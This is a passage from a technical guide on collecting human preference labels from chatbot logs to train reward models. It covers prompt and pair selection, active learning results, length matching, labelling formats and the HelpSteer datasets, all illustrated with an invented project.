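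The cause is the offset from the first section, which makes scores hard to compare across snippets. At Meta, longer conversations got systematically lower scores. Meta therefore switched to prompts whose responses vary widely in score. Two invented snippets show the difference:

| Snippet (invented) | Scores of three responses | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic roleplay, 40 messages in | −3.1, −3.0, −2.9 | −3.0 | 0.007 |
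| Tax question, first message | 4, 1, −2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Choosing by average picks the roleplay, where all three replies are about equally good, while choosing by variance picks the tax question, where the chatbot sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes a bad one. Adding 10 to each of a row's three scores would change their average but not their variance.

Comparing the scores of two answers to the same prompt also cancels the offset, because it affects both scores equally. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou had GPT-4 and their own model answer each prompt. They kept the prompt only if GPT-4's answer scored higher by more than a set margin. This removed only about 10% of prompts, but later filters removed far more, and about 20% of the prepared samples remained for training. With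 filters that strict, a project would have to prepare about 50,000 pairs to end up with 10,000.

High variance among responses can also mean that the prompt is bad. Yu and colleagues argue that a vague request leads a model to guess at different meanings, so the responses vary in quality. Their method favours prompts with a small gap between the best and worst response. *CharacterFlywheel* uses the opposite rule, although both papers come from Meta and share an author, Jason Weston.

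Controlled comparisons from 2025 do not settle the question. The ones below used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The results are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model.

| Comparison | Spread measured across | Better prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
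| Guo and colleagues, on Chatbot Arena conversations | Responses sampled from one model | Wide spread | 36.2% wins, against 33.6% for a random half and 32.9% for the narrowest half |
| He and colleagues, on public instruction data | Five responses from different models | Narrow spread | 3.7 points above prompts with wider spread |
| Yu and colleagues, on WildChat | Best and worst of 64 responses from one model | Small gap, with a long and high-scoring worst response | 57.8% wins, against 48.4% without filtering |

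The "spread" is not the same quantity each time. Guo and colleagues use what they call preference variance. For each pair of responses, they compute the predicted chance that one beats the other, and measure how far those chances lie from 50%:

preference variance = average of (sigmoid(r_i − r_j) − 0.5)² over all pairs of responses

The value ranges from 0 to 0.25. It is about 0.001 for the invented roleplay snippet and about 0.22 for the tax question. Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt with a low value can only produce small updates in DPO training, which is the same cancelling effect described earlier. Their result is only an upper bound, so a high value allows a large update but doesn't guarantee a useful one.

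He and colleagues mixed responses from strong and weak models, so a wide spread there may just mean that a weak model failed, and a good chatbot learns nothing new from that. In the WildChat experiment, the gap was the least effective of the three criteria at removing bad prompts. Used alone, it cut the share of low-quality prompts from 22.9% to 17.7%, while a minimum score for the worst response cut it to 10.4%. Yu and colleagues also note that prompts with wide gaps are not necessarily low-quality. Some ask about coding and other technical subjects, and the team suspects that these are too unspecific to help much in training. The results are compatible with a wide spread being a good sign when the request is clear and a bad sign when it is muddled, though nobody has tested this directly.

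Neither rule is safe to copy blindly. Filtering like Yu and colleagues' also helped on HelpSteer2, where people had scored the responses, raising the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%. But *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied a similar filter to HelpSteer3, and average benchmark scores fell by 1.08 points for one model and 0.67 for another. On WildChat, the filter also removed every prompt that a language model had flagged as possibly unsafe, about 12% of all prompts. A chatbot that has to answer such messages needs labels on them. Guo and colleagues report that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance slightly beat training on all of them, with a win rate of 37.0% against a peak of 36.5%. They describe the labels as human, but He and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as GPT-4's, so this result is not good evidence that the method saves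 annotators' time.

Random selection has performed surprisingly well against more complex methods. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a form of active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples it expects to be most informative. The algorithm chose prompts with the least predictable responses, then pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. It gave almost no improvement in win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. It did help Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs, by preventing that loss. The experiments covered one selection method, models of up to 7 billion parameters, and published datasets of 10,000 examples. They therefore support random sampling from a cleaned pool but provide little evidence about raw logs.

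Other results are more favourable to selection. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds clear gains from adaptive sampling when human labels are scarce, as they are in the invented project. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, trained reward models and got good results by combining broad coverage with moderate gaps between responses. In reinforcement learning, where choosing a prompt takes computing time rather than an annotator's time, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that a filter based on predicted success improved two of six models by 1.7 and 0.8 points for the same number of generated tokens.

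All the variance methods depend on an existing reward model, so they can miss snippets containing errors that the model cannot detect. In the eviction example from the previous section, one response said 43 days and the other said 73. A reward model that does not account for the arithmetic would give them similar scores, so the snippet would look easy and the project would never pay for the label that could correct the mistake.

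To be cautious, the invented project would draw most of each stratum at random and choose perhaps a fifth by the spread of their response scores, after removing prompts that make no sense. Scoring five responses for each of 30,000 candidates means generating 150,000 responses, which is a modest expense compared with 14,000 human judgments. The project should mark the snippets it chose by spread and exclude them from estimates of overall traffic, because the stratum weights do not correct for selection by difficulty.

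### Recent or older prompts

A log covers months or years, during which both the chatbot and its users change. Users try new features, stop asking for things that never worked, and reply to whatever the current model writes. Snippets from an old version therefore contain conversation histories that the new version would not have produced.

Meta tested this by training two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions, and giving them to randomly assigned groups of users. Recent prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6% and engagement breadth by 1.6%. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used the product during the test, and breadth measures how regularly people used it. Nie and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. The prompts were used to train the policy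 during reinforcement learning and nobody labelled them, so the result does not show that fresh snippets make better preference labels.

Another of Meta's results is closer to labelling. The company trained a new reward model each time a batch of labels arrived, always including the older batches, and tested each model on every batch. These are the accuracies for judgments on logged conversations:

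| Reward model trained on labels up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a reward model was not much use on batches that came after its training data. The first row weakens the case for fresh labels, though, because the September model did no worse on December's batch than on October's. If its labels had been going stale, its accuracy should have kept falling. More likely, each batch had its own mix of prompts, responses and annotation questions, and the model did badly on any mix it had not trained on. Meta did not test these causes separately.

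The lower rows are more useful for planning. Adding new batches barely reduced accuracy on old ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to consistent annotation guidelines. A project can therefore keep its old labels and spend each new budget on snippets from the current version's traffic. The invented project would make several smaller draws, each after a new release, instead of drawing 10,000 snippets from a single month.

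## Producing the responses to be compared

A log usually holds one response to each user message, but a comparison requires two. In the Lisbon conversation, the log contains the twelve-item list that the chatbot sent after the complaint about the backpack. The project team has to either get a second response to compare with that list or set the list aside and generate two new responses.

### Where the candidates come from

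| Pair | What the reward model can learn | Shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Logged response and a new one | Whether the current chatbot improves on the version users saw | Recognising the newer version's style |
| Two samples from the current policy | Which of the policy's own habits people prefer | Using length or tone when the content is the same |
| Responses from different models | A wide range of strengths and mistakes | Recognising the stronger model |
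| A response and a deliberate rewrite | The effect of one particular change | Recognising traces of the rewriting |

The logged response doesn't have to be generated, and it is the only candidate with a record of how the user reacted. But it comes from whichever version of the chatbot was running that day, so it may have faults that the current version no longer has.

Two samples from the current policy are the closest match to what the reward model will score later, because reinforcement learning compares the policy's own responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of the responses from models fine-tuned only to imitate human demonstrations, and some from models already being trained with reinforcement learning. The sampling has to be random enough for the two responses to differ, because a model that always picks its most likely next token will write the same response twice.

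If both sampled responses contain the same mistake, a preference label cannot indicate the correct answer. Hu and colleagues therefore mix responses from models of different sizes and settings, and want the better response to come from a model at least as strong as the one being trained.

Rewriting gives the most control over how two responses differ. For example, adding a hair dryer to a good Lisbon list produces a second response that differs in one item. Nie and colleagues at Meta sample some alternative responses from a pool of models and produce others by having a model rewrite a response using expert-written prompts. If every rewrite in a dataset is an improvement, the reward model may simply learn the rewriting model's phrasing. Some rewrites should therefore make a response worse, and some should change only the wording.

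### Learning which model wrote the text

Suppose the invented project pairs every logged response with one from a new version of the model, and annotators prefer the new response 80% of the time. A reward model that learned only to recognise the new version's phrasing would be right on 80% of the pairs, and it would appear just as accurate on a held-out set built the same way. During reinforcement learning, every response comes from the new version, so recognising that phrasing would not help the reward model tell good responses from bad, and the policy might learn to exaggerate the phrasing.

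Comparing the same two models every time can weaken the reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a dataset that always paired Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and recorded the larger model's response as chosen. A reward model trained on it gained 10.0 points on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for random pairs from a pool of 30 models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of diversity. The authorship shortcut could also explain it, since a reward model can fit every label by recognising the larger model's responses, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Chatbots trained directly on the fixed pairs with DPO did very well, so a dataset that makes a good chatbot can still make a poor reward model.

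Mixing the sources is a remedy for both problems, provided each source sometimes wins. The invented project might divide its pairs like this:

| Source of the two responses (invented) | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Two samples from the current policy | 6,000 |
| Current policy and one of several other models | 2,500 |
| Logged response and a new one | 1,000 |
| A response and a rewrite of it | 500 |

It should also report the reward model's accuracy separately for pairs in which one model wrote both responses, because identifying the author can't help the reward model choose between them.

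### Ranking several responses at once

An annotator who has read a long conversation can judge more than two responses to it. Ranking K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36.

Some of the comparisons in a ranking follow from others, however. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information, while six independent comparisons could give six bits. Ranking nine responses gives at most about 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could give 36.

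Ouyang and colleagues ran into this overlap in training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones. Each of nine responses appears in eight pairs, so even one pass repeats the same text eight times. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and making a single update from their average loss:

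loss for one prompt = average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over its K(K−1)/2 pairs

The reward model stopped overfitting and became much more accurate on validation data. Training also took less computation, because the model scores each of the nine responses once instead of processing 36 pairs separately. Averaging over each prompt's pairs keeps a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with six.

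Ranking four responses to each of 2,500 snippets would give the invented project 15,000 pairs but cover only a quarter as many user requests. Ranking makes most sense for the longest conversations, where annotators spend most of their time reading the history.

### How much information a label carries

Some pairs are a waste of a label. If 95% of annotators would choose A, the label will almost certainly favour A, and the project will have paid to confirm what it could have guessed. Under the Bradley-Terry model this has an exact measure. If p is the chance that a labeller prefers A, the information in one label about the score gap is:

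information = p(1 − p)

As described in the first section, a label for A pushes the gap up with strength 1 − p, and a label for B pushes it down with strength p. So the average squared push is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

| Score gap | Chance that A wins | Information per label | Labels needed to match one label on an even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
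| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 | 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |

The best pairs are close in quality but different in content, such as a short packing list and an equally good one that explains each choice. Used alone, p(1 − p) would rank two copies of the same response as an ideal pair, because it depends only on the gap in quality between the two responses. The reward model also has to learn something it can apply to other responses. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) derive a fuller formula that multiplies p(1 − p) by a measure of how differently the two responses would change the reward model's parameters. This second factor is zero for identical responses.

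Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also favour close pairs, but only while the winner is in doubt. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. Methods that target the widest uncertainty would label the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun would label the second. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on real preference datasets.

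People are least reliable on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days. They picked the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small enough that the difference could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes the same assumption in its simulations, which flip labels more often when the gap between responses is small.

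Inconsistency alone does not refute the formula, because p(1 − p) already allows for some. An annotator with a 60% chance of choosing A on each occasion would agree with herself only 52% of the time. The formula does not allow for an annotator who stops reading and guesses, since a guess does not depend on the quality of the responses. If a share g of the labels on an even pair are random guesses, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − g)². At 40% guesses it is 0.09, which is less than a careful label provides on an 88-to-12 pair. A tired annotator may also do something worse than guess at random, such as always picking the longer response.

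Hu and colleagues keep pairs with a moderate gap in quality. GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 5 before any person sees the pair, and they discard pairs with equal scores or extreme gaps, such as 5 against 1. This step removed nearly 60% of their pairs. Because it depends on GPT-4's judgment, it can also discard a pair in which a person would have spotted a serious error that GPT-4 missed.

### PILAF's sampling rule

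Most methods generate responses first and then choose a pair. PILAF changes the generation itself. It uses the current policy and a reference model, which is a fixed earlier version that training keeps the policy close to. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Flip a coin.
2. On heads, sample both responses from the current policy in the ordinary way.
3. On tails, sample one response from an "optimistic" version of the policy and the other from a "conservative" version.
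4. Ask a labeller which response is better, train on the label, and continue with the updated policy.

The two versions need no training of their own. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate token a raw score, and PILAF combines the raw scores of the two models:

optimistic = (1 + β) × policy − β × reference

conservative = (1 − β) × policy + β × reference

Feng and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a token that scores 3 under the policy and 1 under the reference model scores 3.2 in the optimistic version and 2.8 in the conservative one. The optimistic version goes slightly further in the direction training has already taken, and the conservative version goes slightly back, so the label is evidence of whether that direction was right. The rule has no effect in the first round because the policy and the reference model are identical.

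Feng and colleagues prove that, with an exact version of this rule, learning from the labels moves the policy in nearly the direction that most increases the true reward, after a penalty for drifting from the reference model. They then tested the practical version with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Source of each pair | Reward, training in rounds | Drift from reference | Reward minus penalty, in rounds | Reward minus penalty, continuous training |
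|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by the policy's own estimate | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

Higher is better in the reward columns. When training was done in rounds, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through, which Feng and colleagues count as a saving of about 40% in labels and computing. Each pair takes three model runs on average instead of two, which adds little to the total expense if people do the labelling.

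A reward model labelled the responses here in place of people, following the Bradley-Terry formula, and the same model graded the results. Its labels don't include the careless mistakes people can make when two responses are close, so the 40% saving is a best case for a project with human annotators.

### Active selection against random choice

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest gain from choosing which pairs to label. Its reward model had 100 small extra networks attached, each with different random starting weights. For every prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Each small network predicted the chance that one response in a pair would be preferred to the other, and the system requested a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most.

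This method avoids near-identical responses. Predictions of 49%, 50% and 51% have the same average as predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%, but only the second set has a substantial disagreement that a label could resolve. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative, the method's least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and its most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

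With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. That tenfold gap overstates the benefit of choosing pairs, because the conventional method took all its responses from the untrained starting policy, while the new one updated the policy after every 64 labels. The fair comparison is with a version that makes the same updates but labels a random two of the 16 responses. Asghari and colleagues report that choosing the pair gave a large gain over this version too. They also project a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, but they extrapolate this from much smaller runs. The labels came from a simulator, a large reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback.

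Melikidze and colleagues got a different ordering. They generated responses to the UltraFeedback prompts with 30 models and had a language model judge the selected pairs. These are some of the gains over the starting model, in percentage points:

| Rule for choosing the pair | Reward model, on RewardBench 2 | Chatbot trained with DPO, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
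| Greatest uncertainty about which wins | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two responses that may each be the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest gap in quality that is still plausible | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 for chatbots are within the noise. By that standard, choosing pairs by uncertainty did no better than random choice for reward models and produced worse chatbots. Pairing two responses that were both likely to win was worse than random choice for both. The best rule here chose pairs with large gaps, which score low under the p(1 − p) formula. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a clear gap gives a less noisy label.

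The pool of responses probably matters too. When responses come from 30 models of very different ability, a pair with a large gap can expose mistakes that two samples from one policy would rarely show. Oh and colleagues also favoured large estimated gaps, but all their candidates came from a single policy, and random pairs did about as well. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the pool. Active selection reduced the need for data less for reward models than for chatbots. Between 5,000 and 10,000 well-chosen pairs made a better DPO chatbot than 60,000 random ones, while a reward model needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset without active selection.

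*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives a reason for caution about simulated labels. When its experiments switched to real labels from crowd workers, no method's active version beat its random version. This result may not carry over to chat, because the tasks were control problems such as mazes and every method fitted the human labels poorly. Still, the big gains at Google DeepMind and in *ActiveUltraFeedback* both came from experiments with artificial labellers.

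A cautious project would generate about eight responses per snippet, discard pairs with the same content, and choose randomly from the remaining pairs. It could then set aside 2,000 snippets for selection by disagreement, train one reward model on the resulting pairs and another on 2,000 random pairs, and test both on a held-out set of random pairs. This is a cheap test of whether selection by disagreement works with the project's own annotators.

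### Matching length and emojis

Even carefully chosen pairs can differ in surface features that a reward model can exploit. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases among the common ones, and warns that training a policy can amplify them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds an overly agreeable tone.

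Nie and colleagues at Meta deal with some of this before labelling by filtering the generated pairs on constraints such as the difference in length and in the number of emojis. A project could keep a pair only if the longer response is at most 25% longer and the emoji counts differ by no more than one. These limits are invented, as Meta does not give its own. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so at least one will often pass. An annotator who tends to pick the longer response then has much less chance to pass that habit on to the reward model.

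Filtering out every pair of responses with unequal lengths would remove the comparison that matters most to the Lisbon user, who asked for something shorter. A reward model trained only on length-matched pairs also gets no examples in which 600 words are worse than 200, so it may do nothing to stop a policy from growing long-winded.

It seems better to match most pairs and leave perhaps a fifth unmatched, including those where the user asked for a particular length or style. Among the unmatched pairs, the longer response should come from each source about equally often, so that length doesn't become another way to tell the sources apart.

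### Stored conversations and live chats

Nie and colleagues collect judgments in two ways. In static annotation, people read a stored conversation and judge the final response or responses. In interactive annotation, they chat with the model and judge its responses after each turn.

An annotator in a live chat knows what she wanted from the model. The current model has also written every earlier reply, so the whole conversation is near-policy data. Annotators can also deliberately look for failures. Meta runs separate sessions in which they mildly challenge a character to see whether it keeps to its instructions, and write a correct reply themselves if both candidates fail. But people paid to chat may not ask what users ask. Each annotator also creates a different conversation, so measuring agreement requires saving the chats and giving them to other annotators as stored chats.

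Live collection also requires choosing which of the two responses the conversation continues from. If it always continues from the preferred one, the history in later snippets contains only preferred replies, and the reward model gets no examples of how to recover from a bad one. When Meta compared two model versions before launch, it continued each chat from a randomly chosen response so that the history would not favour either model. The same method would work for collecting training data, although annotators may find it annoying to continue from a reply they have just rejected.

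The invented project draws all 10,000 pairs from stored conversations because it needs judgments on real requests and needs several people to judge each pair in its overlap set. If the budget allowed more labels, live chats would be most useful for covering what the log lacks, such as the health conversations that the privacy filter removed or a feature that launched last week.

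## Designing the question put to the labeller

The question put to an annotator comparing two responses to a snippet can be as short as "Which is better?" or as long as a page of ratings. The choice of question affects the cost of each judgment and sometimes changes which response wins.

The table uses invented answers to show how an annotator might judge the Lisbon pair under seven forms of the question. In that pair, response A lacks a rain jacket, and response B includes hiking boots and a hair dryer.

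| Form | Recorded answer | Use in training | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | A is chosen, B rejected | How much better A is, and whether either is good |
| Choice with a tie | A (the other options are B and "about the same") | As above; projects usually drop the ties | Whatever the dropped ties could have taught |
| Graded preference | "A is better", the second of three steps | A is chosen, with a strength of 2 | The reason for the choice |
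| Separate ratings | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 2 | Two targets for a model that predicts ratings, or one pair with A chosen | Differences too small to change a rating |
| Ratings by attribute | Correctness 4 and 2, clarity 5 and 5, and so on | One target per attribute | How much each attribute matters to this user |
| Written reason | A, because boots and a hair dryer won't fit | Text for a model that explains its choices, or notes for an audit | Reasons the annotator did not think to write down |
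| Corrected response | A with a rain jacket added | The corrected list is chosen over the original; it can also serve as an example to imitate | Which of A and B was better, unless the annotator also records it |

### Ties and degrees of preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave their annotators no tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look harder for differences. A tie option can also reduce the amount of training data. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, offered one, and people called 30.9% of pairs equal. The researchers dropped these ties from reward-model training because the usual loss needs a winner. At that rate, the hypothetical project would lose about 4,300 of its 14,000 judgments.

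It doesn't have to drop them. A tie can count as half a vote for each response:

loss for a tie = −½ log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − ½ log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

The loss on a tied pair is smallest when the two scores are equal, so the reward model learns that whatever differs between the responses doesn't matter much. Forced choices would teach the same thing if annotators who saw no difference picked at random, but they may pick the longer response out of habit. Under the guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators who consider two responses tied mark the shorter one as slightly better. This makes the labels for ties consistent, but they then record a rule about length rather than the annotators' preferences.

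Two equally good responses are different from two equally useless ones. Both HelpSteer datasets have a separate option for pairs in which neither response is valid. The later dataset drops a pair if any annotator picks that option. A project with time to spare could send such pairs to someone to write a proper answer.

Graded scales record how much better the winner is. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, gives examples with five steps, including a tie, and with eight steps and no tie. Developers often then discard the strength and train on the winner alone. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of keeping it, where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

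margin loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model currently scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the losses are:

| Recorded strength | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Better | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |

The margin loss trains the reward model to leave a wider score gap when the preference is strong. The scaled loss gives a "much better" label three times the weight of an ordinary one. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

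Scaling the loss by preference strength can also change which response scores higher. Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer B, 40 think A is much better, and the scaled loss gives these labels weights of 1 and 3. The ordinary loss gives B the higher score. If each label enters the scaled loss separately, A scores higher because its labels have a total weight of 120, against 60 for B. That may be right if B would seriously let down a minority of users, but it also gives more influence to annotators who exaggerate.

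### The HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use most of these forms together. For HelpSteer2, annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Then they compared the two responses on the six-step scale and explained their choice. Three to five people judged each pair. NVIDIA averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result to a whole number.

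Wang and colleagues excluded a pair if its three closest scores spanned more than two points. They give an example with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The three closest scores are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair was excluded. This rule removed 10% of pairs. Another 22% had scores that averaged zero and were also left out of training, leaving 7,118 pairs.

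The ratings and preferences mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point rating is often too coarse to separate two decent responses.

For training, the two forms did about equally well. A model that predicted helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on scaled preferences scored 92.7. Predicting all five attributes gave 92.4, so the extra ratings did not improve the overall score. Training on helpfulness ratings first and scaled preferences second gave the best result, 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment to the model's weights. These differences are small, and RewardBench is a flawed test. NVIDIA's team stopped using it for their next dataset, partly because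 some of its correct answers can be identified from their formatting.

Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, ratings keep the same meaning from one prompt to the next, so a company that wants to search its log for the chatbot's worst replies should collect at least some ratings.

HelpSteer3, the later version, has 40,476 preference pairs and keeps the six-step scale. Its guidelines tie each step to the difference in helpfulness ratings: 0 to 1 for "slightly better", 1 to 2 for "better", and 2 or more for "much better". Because these ranges overlap, the invented Lisbon ratings of 4 and 2 fit both "better" and "much better", and careful annotators could record different strengths for the same opinion.

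In HelpSteer3, annotators from the vendor Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from Translated gave many more hedged ones. The HelpSteer3 team suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, or that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced closer responses. Either way, a project should not assume that a "2" means the same thing from different groups of annotators.

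Attribute ratings can also be reused. *RLBFF* (2025) turned HelpSteer3's helpfulness feedback into yes-or-no labels. It labelled a response "yes" if all three annotators had called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" if all three had called it slightly helpful or not helpful. It left all other responses unlabelled.

### Written reasons and corrected responses

Written reasons are hard to train on, even though they seem to be the richest form of feedback. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out an annotator's explanation before naming the preferred response, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained to name only the preferred response. They note that the dataset was small and the explanations free-form, so more structured reasons might do better.

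Reasons are more useful for checking what annotators pay attention to. In HelpSteer3, about half of the explanations contained words related to correctness, and 31% contained words related to length or detail. If half of the invented project's reasons mentioned length, the team should reread the guidelines. At a minute each, writing reasons for all 14,000 judgments would take 233 hours. Writing them only for the 6,000 judgments in the overlap set would take 100 hours, and those reasons are the most useful because they can explain why annotators disagree.

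Writing corrections takes even more work. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that seven scholars built based on Islamic ethical and legal traditions. The scholars marked model responses as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept only questions with at least one unacceptable response. They then wrote or edited a good answer to each question. Pairing these answers with the unacceptable responses gave about 5,400 preference pairs after a year of work.

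Other experts judged the results blind. Training the model to imitate the good answers clearly helped, and the new model won 51.3% of judgments and lost 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs gave 28.0% wins and 20.9% losses against that model, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the pairs added little because the model had already learned from the same sort of answers. The pairs also make the shortcut from the previous section possible, since a model can learn to distinguish an expert's prose from a chatbot's without learning the correction. Making small edits to a response, such as adding the rain jacket, reduces that risk.

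### How the form can change the answer

Two studies collected both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. Bansal and colleagues had 13 people rate responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compare them in pairs. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons. They repeated the process with GPT-3.5 as the labeller.

| Ratings against comparisons | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
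|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one form only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper reports that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements are a tie in one form and a winner in the other, not a reversal of preference. Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the reversals are disagreements between people. The labels were also noisy. If the two sets of human answers had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 33% of the time.

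Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, fixed the biggest of these problems by giving both tasks to the same people. They used 720 response pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the pairs.

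An annotator's ratings and comparisons gave the same result 60% of the time and opposite winners 12% of the time. Two annotators comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time and picked opposite winners 19% of the time. So changing the form of the question made people disagree with themselves almost as often as they disagreed with someone else. Annotators agreed with each other about as often on ratings as on comparisons, which is evidence against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable.

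Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. I am more cautious about the cause because nobody repeated the same task, so the study cannot separate the effect of the question's form from ordinary inconsistency in the labellers' answers.

 The instructions were also deliberately generic and left "quality" undefined, so annotators were free to weigh things differently each time.

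The form of the question also affects test results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's 39.2%, against 33.9% for a random response. When people rated the responses separately, the comparison-trained model's advantage disappeared. A project that trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons may therefore overestimate its progress.

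### Inferring strength with ResponseRank

Asking annotators how strong their preference is takes time, and people use rating scales differently. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer strength from other information, such as how long the annotator took. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

Raw times are misleading, because some annotators read slowly and some responses are long. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups where they should mean roughly the same thing:

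1. Group the labels, for example by annotator and by length of response.
2. Rank the pairs in each group from the fastest decision to the slowest.
3. Add an imaginary pair with a score gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model to make its score gaps follow that ranking.

Suppose one annotator took 20 seconds over the Lisbon pair and 60 over another pair of similar length. If s₁ and s₂ are the reward model's gaps between the chosen and rejected responses in the two pairs, the probability of the ranking is:

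P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is the imaginary pair. Gaps of 2 for Lisbon and 0.5 for the other pair give a probability of 0.46. Swapping the gaps gives 0.14, so training favours giving the wider gap to the pair that was decided faster. With only one pair in a group, the formula becomes e^s / (e^s + 1), which is Bradley-Terry, so labels without any strength signal can go into the same training run.

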